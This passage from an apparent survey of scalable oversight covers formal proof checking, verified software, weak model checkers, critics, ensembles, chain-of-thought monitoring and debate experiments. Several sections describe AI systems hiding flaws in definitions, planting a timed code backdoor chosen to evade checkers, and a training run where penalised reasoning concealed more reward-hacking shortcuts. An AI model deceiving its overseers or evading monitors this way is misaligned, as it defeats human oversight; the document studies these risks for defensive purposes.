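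To read a statement, an overseer must know Lean and the field's definitions, but need not be able to find or follow the proof. The overseer therefore needs an absolute level of skill rather than a lead over the system. That level varies a lot between problems. The statement of one OpenAI result, on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, takes nine lines and uses a definition from Lean's standard library, which human experts have checked. Leech and colleagues see little room to rig that statement, but a proposed statement of the Hodge conjecture needs more than 10,000 lines of new definitions.

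The overseer also has to do more when AI systems write the definitions as well as the proofs. A system trying to mislead its overseer would have a better chance of hiding a flaw in a definition, which people have to check, than in a proof, which the kernel checks.

Small tests can catch an empty statement without anyone having to understand the main proof. For example, a theorem that every circuit for some job must be large would be trivially true if no circuit could do the job. Go Check Yourself therefore proved in Lean that circuits of moderate size for the list problem do exist.

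### Proofs about software

Proof assistants can also check claims about programs. The statement to be proved describes how a program must behave, and the proof covers every input the statement allows. This work used to be extremely slow. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*. Claude wrote the proofs, sometimes after patching bugs it had found. A security property is usually a much narrower claim than the one proved for seL4, which was that the code does everything its specification requires. Even so, few projects could have spared years of expert work for each library.

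One of the proofs shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Ordinary testing could try only some of those inputs. But the proof doesn't cover larger inputs or multi-threaded programs, and a program that never has a memory error can still give the wrong answer. Proofs about software also rely on a formal model of how the machine behaves, and a faulty chip may not match it.

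Proving that a program gives the right answer requires a complete description of what "right" means, and it is easy to leave something out, even for a program that sorts a list of numbers.

| Specification | A program that meets it | Its output for 3, 1, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| The output is in ascending order | Always return an empty list | (empty) |
| The output is in ascending order and contains the same values as the input | Sort the list and drop repeats | 1, 3 |
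| The output is in ascending order and contains each value as often as the input does | Any ordinary sorting program | 1, 3, 3 |

All three programs have valid proofs that they meet their specifications, and a kernel would accept each proof. An overseer who read only "verified" would have no reason to prefer the third program.

Wentworth's older claim, that writing an exact specification can take as much work as writing the code, is too pessimistic for cases like these. The last row of the table describes what every sorting program should do, however complicated its code. The requirement "no memory errors" applies to thousands of programs with little change. The classification of simple groups has about 7,700 lines of Lean for every line of essential definitions.

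But these tasks suit the method unusually well. Famous open problems can usually be stated briefly, and programmers already agree on what a memory error is. For an app with dozens of screens, most of the work may be deciding what each screen should do in each situation, and a full specification could be nearly as long as the program. Making proofs easier to produce doesn't help a customer who hasn't worked out what they want. For software like this, Wentworth's claim still seems about right.

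### Work that has no formal statement

An ideal checker would be sound, need little compute, and be hard to fool even for a system trained to get past it. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) argues that such checkers exist only in formal domains, like proof checking, running programs and the rules of games. Nobody knows how to formalise a claim like "this drug target is promising", because "promising" has no exact definition and the answer depends on facts about the body that no set of axioms contains. A proof checker could confirm that a conclusion follows from the laboratory results, but not that the results are accurate.

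For some tasks, writing the statement would amount to solving the problem. A formal version of "this head scan shows no bleeding" would have to define bleeding in terms of the brightness of points in an image. Anyone who had a reliable definition could use it to diagnose patients directly, without the AI system.

Even running a program can be an incomplete test. In one experiment, Reddy M and Karmakar treat a program's score on eight input-output pairs as the ground truth. A program could match all eight and still behave differently from the intended one on a ninth input.

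The success of proof checkers is therefore weak evidence about oversight in medicine, law or management, where people can rarely state the goal exactly. Requiring formal statements everywhere would also mean rejecting good work that doesn't fit them, a loss that Reddy M and Karmakar call the "legibility tax".

Overseers can still formalise parts of a task. A team assessing a drug target could have a kernel check the derivation behind its statistical method, while people judged the experiments and decided what counts as promising. Mistakes would then be more likely to go unnoticed in the parts that people judged. The three papers in OpenAI's collection that the company withdrew over a sign error had no Lean proofs.

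## What a weaker checker catches and misses

A proof assistant almost never accepts a wrong proof, but most work has no formal statement to prove. The checker is then usually a person or another language model, and both make mistakes. An overseer who relies on such a checker needs to know how often it is wrong, and whether it tends to accept bad work or reject good work.

### Two rates and a summary

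Two rates describe a checker that answers "correct" or "incorrect". One is the share of correct answers it accepts. The other is its *catch rate*, the share of wrong answers it rejects. Neither means much alone, because a checker that accepts everything gets 100% on the first and 0% on the second. *Balanced accuracy*, the average of the two, is 50% for any checker that ignores what it reads.

Some checkers give a suspicion score instead of a verdict, and the overseer chooses the threshold above which to reject an answer. A lower threshold catches more errors but rejects more right answers. The AUC (area under the curve) summarises performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

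Suppose a checker gives three wrong answers suspicion scores of 9, 6 and 4, and two right answers scores of 5 and 2. There are six ways to pair a wrong answer with a right one, and the wrong one scores higher in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Rejecting every answer that scores above 3 catches all three errors but also rejects a right answer, while rejecting only those above 5 keeps both right answers but misses an error. Which threshold is better depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, which the AUC doesn't measure.

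### Stronger systems make less obvious errors

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models check one another's work. Fourteen were open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and the other was GPT-4o. Each model acted as a *generator*, answering each of 4,444 questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning 64 times. The researchers took eight of each model's answers to each question, half right and half wrong where possible. All 15 models then judged these answers without an answer key.

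Most checkers recognised correct answers well, usually accepting more than 70% of them and nearly all of those from the strongest generators. But they rejected a much smaller share of wrong answers as the generators improved. In mathematics, the checker Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a weak generator, but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B, a strong one. The same pattern appeared in all three subjects and for nearly every checker. The drop is probably not mainly due to strong models failing on harder questions, because the comparison used only questions that every generator had got wrong at least once.

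Zhou and colleagues attribute this to weak and strong models making different kinds of mistakes. A weak model contradicts itself or makes a slip that is easy to see. A strong model may overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from that mistake, producing a tidy solution with a wrong answer. Another model, used to count surface errors, found fewer in solutions from stronger generators.

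None of these models was trying to fool its checker, so mistakes can become harder to find as systems improve, even without deception.

How much a checker's own ability at the task helps depends on how hard the questions are. On questions of medium difficulty, models that were better at solving were also steadily better at checking, with a correlation above 0.9. On hard mathematics, balanced accuracy levelled off at around 65%, and on hard questions in the other two subjects it barely rose with ability at all. Replacing a small checker, Qwen2.5-7B, with the moderately better GPT-4o also made little difference when the answers came from strong generators. These models are old, and a far more capable checker might do better.

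Checkers also rejected more correct answers when the questions were hard. They tended to solve the problem themselves and compare results, but their own solutions to hard problems were often wrong. In the hard group, 39% of the false rejections involved such a mistake. Even if checking is easier than solving in principle, a checker that solves the problem again gets no benefit from that.

Facts are a more favourable case for a weaker checker, because they are easier to recognise than to recall. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models on invented facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures the disease Blue Striped Axzazari. The models learned to confirm the right cure before they could name it, and when later trained on other subjects, they kept the ability to confirm it for longer than the ability to name it. But after the researchers retrained them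 on a changed version of a fact, the models gave only the new answer when asked a question, yet accepted both the old and new answers when checking. A model like this could check facts it cannot produce, but it would also accept out-of-date ones.

### When checkers lean towards "correct"

False acceptances can be common even when checking is mostly comparison. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 small models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, as judges. The judges saw each question, a reference answer and another model's solution. The best judge gave the right verdict 89.6% of the time. Roughly 60 to 65% of the top three judges' mistakes were accepting a wrong answer.

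That split probably understates how much they leaned towards acceptance, because there were probably fewer wrong solutions to accept than right ones to reject. Suppose 20% of the solutions are wrong, the judge errs on 10.5% of all solutions, and 62% of those errors are false acceptances. The judge then accepts about a third of the wrong solutions and rejects only 5% of the right ones.

Some of these mistakes may come from the program that decided which solutions were right, rather than from the judges. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, six judges of quite different sizes all scored between 79.2% and 79.7% when they could reason at length. Laddha and colleagues attribute the low scores to the difficulty of judging common sense. But the judges had the reference answers, and such similar scores could also mean that the program misread some of the solutions.

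A system can also reach a correct final answer through faulty work. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, studied models that reach correct answers to hard science problems by guessing, searching or recalling a formula when the problem calls for a derivation. One model, asked to find the shape of a hanging elastic rope, got stuck, recalled that the answer was a parabola, and added two lines of justification. Correct answers reached this way can mislead an overseer who takes them as evidence that the system can be trusted with the next problem, where it may have nothing to recall.

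Experts with PhDs labelled 300 solutions, and a panel of three leading models judged the same solutions by majority vote, with no model voting on its own work. The panel found 61% of the shortcuts the experts had confirmed and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions. It found 76% of the shortcuts in mathematics, 58% in physics and 44% in chemistry.

Many of the misses came from problems that the judges could not solve themselves. For example, a model that had to identify a thallium salt recalled thallium sulfate and confirmed that it is 81% metal, as the problem required. It never ruled out the carbonate (87%) or the nitrate (77%). A judge that cannot work out which other salts had to be ruled out sees only a correct calculation. In another case, a model claimed to have checked exhaustively that a number was prime. An earlier version of the automatic judge believed the claim, but an expert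 did the arithmetic and found that the number was 23² × 1,867.

Checking each step separately did not solve the problem, since every step of a shortcut can be correct. A step checker passed every step of 15% of the shortcut solutions, and it flagged 53% of the honest ones for small slips. The experts' labels are also imperfect, because only one expert labelled each solution and some cases were borderline. Even better judges would not have agreed with them every time.

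### Why accepted answers can still get more reliable

A better generator makes fewer errors, so a checker can catch a smaller share of them without letting more through. Suppose two systems each produce 1,000 answers, and a checker accepts 95% of the correct answers from each.

| | Weaker system | Stronger system |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers produced | 500 | 900 |
| Wrong answers produced | 500 | 100 |
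| Share of wrong answers caught | 80% | 40% |
| Correct answers accepted | 475 | 855 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 100 | 60 |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 17% | 7% |

In general, if w is the share of answers that are wrong, c the catch rate and a the share of correct answers accepted, then

share of accepted answers that are wrong = w(1 − c) / (w(1 − c) + (1 − w)a).

The checker catches half as large a share of the stronger system's errors, yet an accepted answer from that system is much more likely to be right. An overseer could reasonably prefer the stronger system for routine work where mistakes are harmless. But checking reduces the share of wrong answers from 50% to 17% for the weaker system, and only from 10% to 7% for the stronger one, so most of the reliability with the stronger system comes from the system the overseer is supposed to be checking.

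The calculation also treats all errors as equally bad. The checker misses 60 of the stronger system's errors and 100 of the weaker one's, so the stronger system does more harm overall if its average undetected error is more than about 1.7 times as harmful. This could easily happen, because people tend to give stronger systems more important work, and an error that goes unnoticed for a year can do more damage than one found the next morning.

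The 10% error rate is not reassuring if the errors are deliberate, because it describes a system that is trying to get the answers right. A system could instead write good code for months, then submit one program with a backdoor when it matters most. The overseer would then depend on the checker catching that one program. The chance of that may be lower than 40%, because the system would choose the kind of flaw the checker tends to miss.

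The overseer has an advantage if the plan works only when several errors all go unnoticed. If the overseer has an independent 40% chance of catching each error, five errors will all get through only about 8% of the time, and catching one may expose the rest.

### Critics and second opinions

An overseer who would not find an error alone may still recognise it when a critic points it out. Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to criticise summaries (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022). People who saw the criticisms found about 50% more flaws than people who did not. However, the models were better at telling good answers from bad ones than at describing the flaws.

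Two years later, McAleese and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained language models as critics to review computer code. The critics caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but they also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones. The human reviewers were worse than the critic at finding bugs but still improved the result, because they could tell that some of its complaints were false.

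Sorting real alarms from false ones takes more of the overseer's time as the overseen system improves. Suppose a critic finds 60% of errors and raises a false alarm on 10% of correct answers. If the system is right half the time, six out of seven alarms are real, but if it is right 99% of the time, only about one in 18 is. Critics can also argue with the system in front of a judge, as in debate.

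A second model can be useful without writing any criticism. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, measured how surprised one model is by another's answer. The second model reads the answer and assigns each word (or part of a word) the probability p it would have given it at that point. The measure of surprise is

surprise = exp(−average of log p).

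The result is 1 if the second model gave every word a probability of 1, and 10 if it gave the words of a two-word answer probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, this measure separated right from wrong answers with an average AUC of 0.73. The answering model's own uncertainty scored only 0.59, because that uncertainty is low when the model is confidently wrong.

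The capability gap between the two models did not predict how well the check worked on MMLU (the correlation was 0.11). One of the best results, an AUC of 0.90, came from two models of about the same size made by different developers. On trivia questions, the answering model's own uncertainty was often the better signal. Gorbett and Jana conclude that on knowledge tasks, a checker of similar size can be good enough if it differs from the system it checks. This is encouraging for overseers about as capable as the system, but it is weaker evidence for less capable ones, because the checker was the more accurate model in all the pairs the paper highlights.

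### Combining many weak checkers

If one weak checker misses most errors, several together might catch more. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) describes Weaver, a system that combined 33 checkers. Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters, answered each question 100 times, and Weaver used the checkers' scores to choose an answer.

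| How the answer was chosen | Average accuracy on four tests |
|---|---|
| Take the first answer | 68.4% |
| Average the scores of ten highly ranked checkers | 69.1% |
| Take the most common answer | 72.2% |
| Weight the checkers by estimated accuracy (Weaver) | 87.7% |
| Use a perfect checker | 91.9% |

Weighting all the checkers equally helped very little, because the poor ones weakened the combined judgment. Weaver gives more weight to the better checkers, which it identifies by how often the checkers agree with each other, using very few known answers.

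A simplified version shows how this is possible. Suppose half the answers are right, and each checker is as accurate on right answers as on wrong ones. If two checkers with accuracies p and q make independent mistakes, then

2 × (share of verdicts on which they agree) − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1).

If checkers A and B agree on 74% of answers, A and C on 58%, and B and C on 56%, the only better-than-chance accuracies that fit are 90% for A, 80% for B and 60% for C. When A accepts an answer that B and C both reject, the answer has a 60% chance of being right, although a majority vote would reject it. Weaver's own model allows different accuracies for right and wrong answers, and it uses correct labels for about 1% of the questions to estimate how often the answers are right.

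The method fails if the checkers share their mistakes. Suppose C is a copy of B. They agree on every answer, and each agrees with A on 74%. The same equations give B and C an accuracy of 100% and A only 74%, so the best of the three gets the lowest rating. Many real models learn from similar data, though they are not copies. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that extra checkers helped less and less, which they attribute partly to shared biases on hard questions.

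Laddha and colleagues give a formula for the variance of a panel's errors, and it implies that K equally good judges are worth about

K / (1 + (K − 1) × r)

independent ones, where r is the correlation between their errors. With r = 0.3, 33 judges are worth about three, and no number of judges is worth more than 3.3. In their own experiment, the best panel of three scored 89.61%, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge. (If the scoring program was wrong about some answers, that would also make the judges' errors look shared.) Ren and colleagues found that adding a weaker model as a third vote could lower a panel's agreement with experts, from 75.4% to 72.7%.

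Weaver's gain is also large because its job is easier than that of most overseers. It chooses the best of 100 answers, so a good one only has to stand out from the rest, whereas an overseer with a single answer has to decide whether it is good enough. Some of Weaver's 33 checkers were also about as large as the model they checked.

A follow-up experiment gives further evidence that a checker needs little general ability. Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a model with 400 million parameters to imitate the combined verdicts. On graduate-level science questions, it kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy, although it was less than a hundredth the size of the model that wrote the answers. It learned from questions in the same test, so it would probably do much worse on other tests.

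### Reading the system's reasoning

Many current models write out a *chain of thought*, text in which they work through a task before answering. An overseer who can read it may need to know much less about the subject. For example, one model that Ren and colleagues studied wrote "I will bet on a small solution I missed" before proposing an answer, and a reader can see that this is a guess without knowing any mathematics.

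*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, recommends more research on reading models' reasoning for signs that they intend to misbehave. It also acknowledges that this method, like every other known method of oversight, misses some misbehaviour.

Reading the reasoning can even make a judge worse if it follows the argument instead of checking it. In one experiment by Laddha and colleagues, a small judge had to compare final answers to school mathematics problems with reference answers. It was right 96% of the time when it gave a one-word verdict, and 85.5% when it could think at length. The extra errors were mostly on solutions with plausible steps and a wrong result. But longer thinking raised another small judge's accuracy from 71% to 95% on a test of which noun a pronoun refers to, where the judge has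 to work through the sentence.

A model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, may also become less informative. *Loss of Oversight*, a 2026 report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), drew on interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, government, universities and non-profit groups. AISI's summary, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, lists four places to look for trouble: a model's chain of thought, its internal activations, its actions, and its messages to other AI systems.

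UK AISI thinks current oversight techniques largely work well, but it identifies more than twenty ways oversight could get worse. One is that developers could build models that reason entirely in their internal state, leaving no written reasoning for an overseer to read. Experts disagreed about whether such models will become the norm.

Training can also weaken the link between what a model writes and what it does. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions that suggest cheating became 26% more common. The share of its shortcuts that the model didn't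 mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If those features fairly measure how often the model cheated, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, there were 126 by the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46. An overseer who only counted suspicious words would have seen a large improvement while the cheating got worse. Skill at reading would have been of limited use, because more than a third of the shortcuts were unmentioned by the end.

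In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop.

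## What a judge needs in debate experiments

When a model's written reasoning leaves out something important, an overseer can have a second model argue against the first. The theorems on debate assume that the judge gets every small step right. Experiments with human and model judges show how often they do and what causes their mistakes.

### Finding evidence and judging it

In early experiments, debate did best when the debaters could read something the judge couldn't. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues asked people questions about long stories that only the debaters could see. The judges were more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, many of the mistakes in the consultancies happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between strong language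 models also helped weaker judges in this setting. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tried tasks such as mathematics, programming and logic, where the judge had the same material as the debaters. Debate's lead over consultancy was smaller there, and debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) suggest in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that some of the early gains came from finding evidence rather than from checking answers better. Suppose the question is whether a ship's captain knew about a leak. If a debater quotes the line in which the engineer tells him, even a weak judge can see the answer. Now suppose the judge has a 60-line program and must decide whether it is correct. A debater can only point to a line and claim that it fails on some input, and the judge still has to work out whether it does.

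Help finding evidence is useful in practice, since nobody reads a million lines of code. But an experiment that hides a story from the judge mostly measures how a capable reader does without the text. The long-run worry is that an overseer will have the text and still be unable to tell whether it is right.

Debate can also look much better than consultancy partly because of how experimenters choose the answer the consultant defends. In many of these experiments, the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes it scores 50%. If the consultant instead defended its own answer and was right 90% of the time, the same judge would score 90%.

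### Five pairs of debaters and judges

Elasky and colleagues avoided both problems. In their debates, one model, the proposer, solves a problem, and another, the critic, says whether it agrees and why. A weaker model, the judge, sees the problem, the answer and the arguments, and decides whether the answer is correct. They compared this with consultancy, in which the proposer defends its answer and there is no critic. The tasks were 976 programming-contest problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must infer a rule from example grids and produce the exact grid that follows from it.

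They scored the judges with a measure called macro-F1, which, like balanced accuracy, gives little credit to a judge who accepts everything. For each of the two verdicts, "correct" and "incorrect",

F1 = 2 × right uses / (2 × right uses + wrong uses + missed cases),

and macro-F1 is the average of the two. Suppose 75 of 100 answers are correct and a judge accepts them all. Its accuracy is 75%. Its F1 is 150/175, or 0.86, for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is only 0.43.

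| Debater and judge | Task | Solved alone by debater / judge | Gain from debate over consultancy (macro-F1, points) | Judge did its own checking: consultancy / debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% / 28.8% | +15.7 | 100% / 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% / 12.5% | +14.0 | 88% / 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% / 65.2% | +14.0 | 99% / 98% |
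| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% / 59.0% | +1.4 | 82% / 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% / 52.0% | −0.2 | 67% / 53% |

Debate clearly helped three of the five judges. The results for the other two are consistent with no effect, though the experiment could have missed a gain of up to about 3 to 5 points. With simpler judge instructions, the gain for Qwen3.5-35B fell from 14.0 points to 7.3 because the judge did better in consultancy. With that result included, the gains range from about 7 to 16 points.

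The gap in problem-solving ability doesn't predict which pairs benefit from debate. One pair with a gap of 8.5 points gained 14 points, while the pair that gained nothing had a gap of 13.2 points. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only one puzzle in eight, yet its verdicts after a debate were right 92% of the time.

Elasky and colleagues found that a better predictor was the critic's lead over the judge at one skill, telling right answers from wrong ones. They compared how well the critic classified the proposer's answers with how well the judge did when it saw only the answer. The critics in the top three pairs were clearly better than their judges. For gpt-oss, the critic was slightly worse, and for the smaller Qwen pair it was better by 0.7 points. So a *larger* gap helped, provided the critic was ahead and was trying to be right.

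This relationship is partly arithmetic. If a judge adopts the critic's verdicts, it will gain roughly the critic's score minus its own starting score, which is nearly the same as the gap. The three judges that gained did end up within 3 points of their critics. It is more informative that they used the critic's signal at all, but with only five pairs, even that pattern needs more testing before it can be treated as a rule.

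### Checking a critic or repeating it

Elasky and colleagues propose, as a second condition, that the judge must treat the critic's argument as a claim to check. In one problem, the program had to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes added up to a given total. The judge had accepted the program after running the sample inputs. The critic then pointed out that the total can never be less than 2n − 1. For three nodes the minimum is 5, but the program also accepted totals of 3 and 4. The judge derived the limit for itself, made up a test that neither debater had run, and rejected the program.

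The gpt-oss judge did the opposite in another case. The program printed 4 for an input of 0, where the right answer was 1. The critic had identified this input but was wrong about what the program would print. The judge wrote out a table of test results in which the program had a special rule for 0 and printed 1. The program had no such rule. The judge declared the critic mistaken, with a confidence of 0.99.

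In the transcripts, the two judges that gained nothing did less of their own checking when a critic was present. For gpt-oss, the share of correct verdicts based on its own checking fell from 82% to 31%. The exact percentages are uncertain because a single AI model labelled the transcripts and no person reviewed its labels. But labelling errors are unlikely to explain a drop that large.

It is less clear that checking made the difference. Gemini 3 Flash wrongly accepted 8.3% of all answers after debates, the same as its critic. It checked nearly everything but did hardly better than it would have by always copying the critic's verdict. The gpt-oss judge, which checked much less, was wrong in 16.9% of cases and its critic in 20.3%, so it would have done worse by copying. In these experiments the critic's lead and the judge's checking were either both present or both missing, so we can't tell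 from them how a judge with a good critic and poor checking would do.

None of these critics was trying to mislead the judge, and checking should matter more when the critic is dishonest. An overseer who copies a critic in effect lets the critic decide, which is safe only while the critic is trustworthy.

A further test changed only the judge. Elasky and colleagues replaced Qwen3.5-35B with the larger Qwen3.5-122B and had it judge the same transcripts.

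| | Smaller judge | Larger judge |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 69.2 | 80.5 |
| Debate | 83.3 | 83.7 |
| Gain from debate | 14.0 | 3.3 |

The larger judge did much better than the smaller one when neither had a critic, but almost the same when both had one. So a critic can make up for most of what a weaker judge lacks, at least when the judge can follow its arguments. The critic also seems to limit how well the judge does, since using the larger judge in the debates improved the results very little.

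Debate mostly reduced false acceptances. The published error rates imply that the Opus judge caught about 30% of wrong answers in consultancy and 53% in debate. The Gemini judge's rate rose from about half to 78%, and that of the larger Qwen pair's judge rose from about 39% to 67%. Even with debate, the Opus judge still accepted nearly half of the wrong answers. When a debate misled a judge about a puzzle, the judge had usually accepted the proposer's rule without testing it against the examples, then carefully checked the grid against that rule.

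The critic's opening message produced nearly all of the benefit. For the three judges that gained, adding the later speeches left 94 to 99% of verdicts unchanged. Giving the judge a second independent consultant instead of a critic didn't help, so the benefit didn't come simply from more text. The experiment is therefore better evidence for critics than for long debates. This is rather different from the theory, in which debate helps because the exchange narrows a dispute until the judge can settle it.

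A debate experiment also needs a reliable answer key. In an earlier experiment on different programming tasks, judges who saw a debate seemed to have a false acceptance rate of 90%, compared with 30% for judges who saw only the answer. Elasky and colleagues traced this to faulty tests and ambiguous instructions. One task asked for a date range with both ends included, so 1 to 10 January should give ten days. Its test expected nine, so a judge who accepted a correct program was marked wrong. An automated review found problems with 646 of the 1,140 tasks.

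### Letting the debaters change their minds

If a weak judge can't decide between two experts, the experts could try to settle the matter themselves. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, using 620 expert-level questions on which two strong models disagreed and one was right. In each round, both models look for the crux of their disagreement, the premise or step on which it depends. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five rounds, and a weaker model gives the final answer.

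| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate with fixed positions | 49.2% |
| Both experts advise separately | 57.0% |
| Experts resolve their disagreement | 62.1% |
| Always trust the better expert | 64.6% |

Debate did about as well as picking one of the two experts at random. Resolving the disagreement worked better. With one pair of experts, it helped the weakest judges most. Compared with debate, their scores were 6.3 points higher, while those of two stronger tiers of judges were 3.7 and 2.8 points lower.

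But the judge had very little to do. The experts reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and the judge accepted what they had agreed on 605 times out of 607. The method suits weak judges because it depends so little on them. Its accuracy is much the same whoever is judging, whereas debate becomes less accurate as the judge gets weaker.

Jiang and colleagues assume that the experts are honest. Even honest experts sometimes agreed on a wrong answer, and the judge then accepted it. Two dishonest experts could agree on a falsehood in the first round. The method may be reasonable for an overseer who trusts both models and only wants the best available answer. But it offers almost no protection against the models, and protection is the usual reason for having an overseer. It also did slightly worse on average than always trusting the better expert, although an overseer may not know in advance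 which one that is.

### What people believe beforehand

Unlike these model judges, people often have an opinion before the debate begins. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) measured that opinion and then looked at whether debate changed it, using 507 human decisions from five experiments.

The questions concerned ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and images of black holes. Participants first said which of two general statements they believed, for example that humans have or have not built reliable supersonic aircraft. They then chose between two more specific statements, for example that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or that it funded exploratory research and gave up. After that, they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus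 4.5, with three short speeches on each side, and chose again.

Among the 92 people in the main debate experiment, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the consultancy experiment, 80 people questioned a single model that argued for one of the statements, and their accuracy did not really change (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

The debate group started well below 50%, so some of its improvement could have come from people changing their answers at random. The direction of the changes is evidence against this. Of the 23 people who switched, 19 moved from the wrong answer to the right one, compared with the 13 or so expected from random switching, given that 54 of the 92 had started out wrong. In the consultancy group, 16 people switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one.

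Judges' average confidence rose from 58% to 68% after a debate and from 57% to 73% after a consultancy, but the consultancy didn't make its judges any more accurate. An overseer therefore can't take growing confidence as a sign that the conversation is helping.

Confidence was a better guide to accuracy after debates. In a larger group that included people from the deliberation experiment, 61.3% of all answers were right, compared with 75% of those given with at least 85% confidence, which made up only about 28% of the total. An overseer could act on the confident verdicts and send the rest to someone else, but a quarter of the confident answers were wrong.

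Prior belief made a big difference to where people ended up.

| General belief at the start | People | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| False | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |

Those who began with a false general belief improved the most, though neither group's change was statistically significant by itself. They were still wrong more often than right after reading the debate. People can apparently keep a false picture of the field even after reading a decent argument against it. In the chain of steps, this is a problem with knowing the field, which then interferes with judging.

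People who were less confident beforehand also seemed to gain about 4 to 5 points more, but the difference was too small to be reliable. Such a difference would make sense if unsure judges read both sides more openly.

#### Does a correction spread?

Ideally, an overseer who learns from one debate would also judge related questions better. To test whether this happens, Carro and colleagues gave 89 people a debate on one question and then asked them a different question about the same topic. For example, someone who had read about the American ban on supersonic flights might have to say whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight.

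Accuracy was 50.6% on the first question and 58.4% on the second. This is weak evidence for the paper's claim that the benefit transfers, because the plausible range for the second figure (49% to 67%) includes chance accuracy and the two questions may not have been equally hard. The result doesn't rule out transfer either, since the final score is almost the same as in the main experiment. If corrections don't carry over to other questions, an overseer would need a separate debate for nearly every question, which would be slow.

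#### AI models in the same role

When Carro and colleagues used AI models as judges, the effect of debate varied by model. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be chance, and Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

These figures don't show that people are better judges than AI models in general. GPT-5.2 started at 85% because it already knew most of the answers, which left little for the debate to add. People started near or below 50%, so they had more to gain from a debate that supplies missing facts.

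To make the comparison fairer, Carro and colleagues also gave some models a false general belief through their instructions. With a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% after it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2%. These results are hard to interpret because the instructions told the models both to answer from the assigned point of view and to revise it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. A model that stuck to the false belief may have been following the first instruction rather than failing to identify the correct answer.

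### Several judges instead of one

If single judges are unreliable, a panel might do better. For three independent judges who are each right with probability p, the chance that the majority is right is

p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

With p = 0.6 this gives 65%, so voting helps a little. With p = 0.44, about where people with a false general belief ended up after a debate, it gives 41%, so voting makes things slightly worse, because it amplifies whichever way the panel's members lean.

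Carro and colleagues put the individual answers of people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and counted the votes. The groups were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting votes by confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%. After the debate, groups in which most members had begun with the true general belief were right 83.3% of the time. Groups in which most had begun with the false one were right 41.7% of the time, which is close to what the formula predicts.

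These were the largest gains of any method in the study, but they are less impressive than they look. The groups started lower than most individuals, and their final 62.5% is barely above the 61.3% that largely the same people reached individually. Weighting by confidence made only two more of the 72 groups correct. The researchers formed the groups afterwards, so nobody served on a panel that voted.

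Discussion didn't help. In another experiment, people read a debate and then talked about it in small groups for 3 to 10 minutes. They were right 63.0% of the time before talking and 62.2% after. When a person discussed the question with two AI models, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

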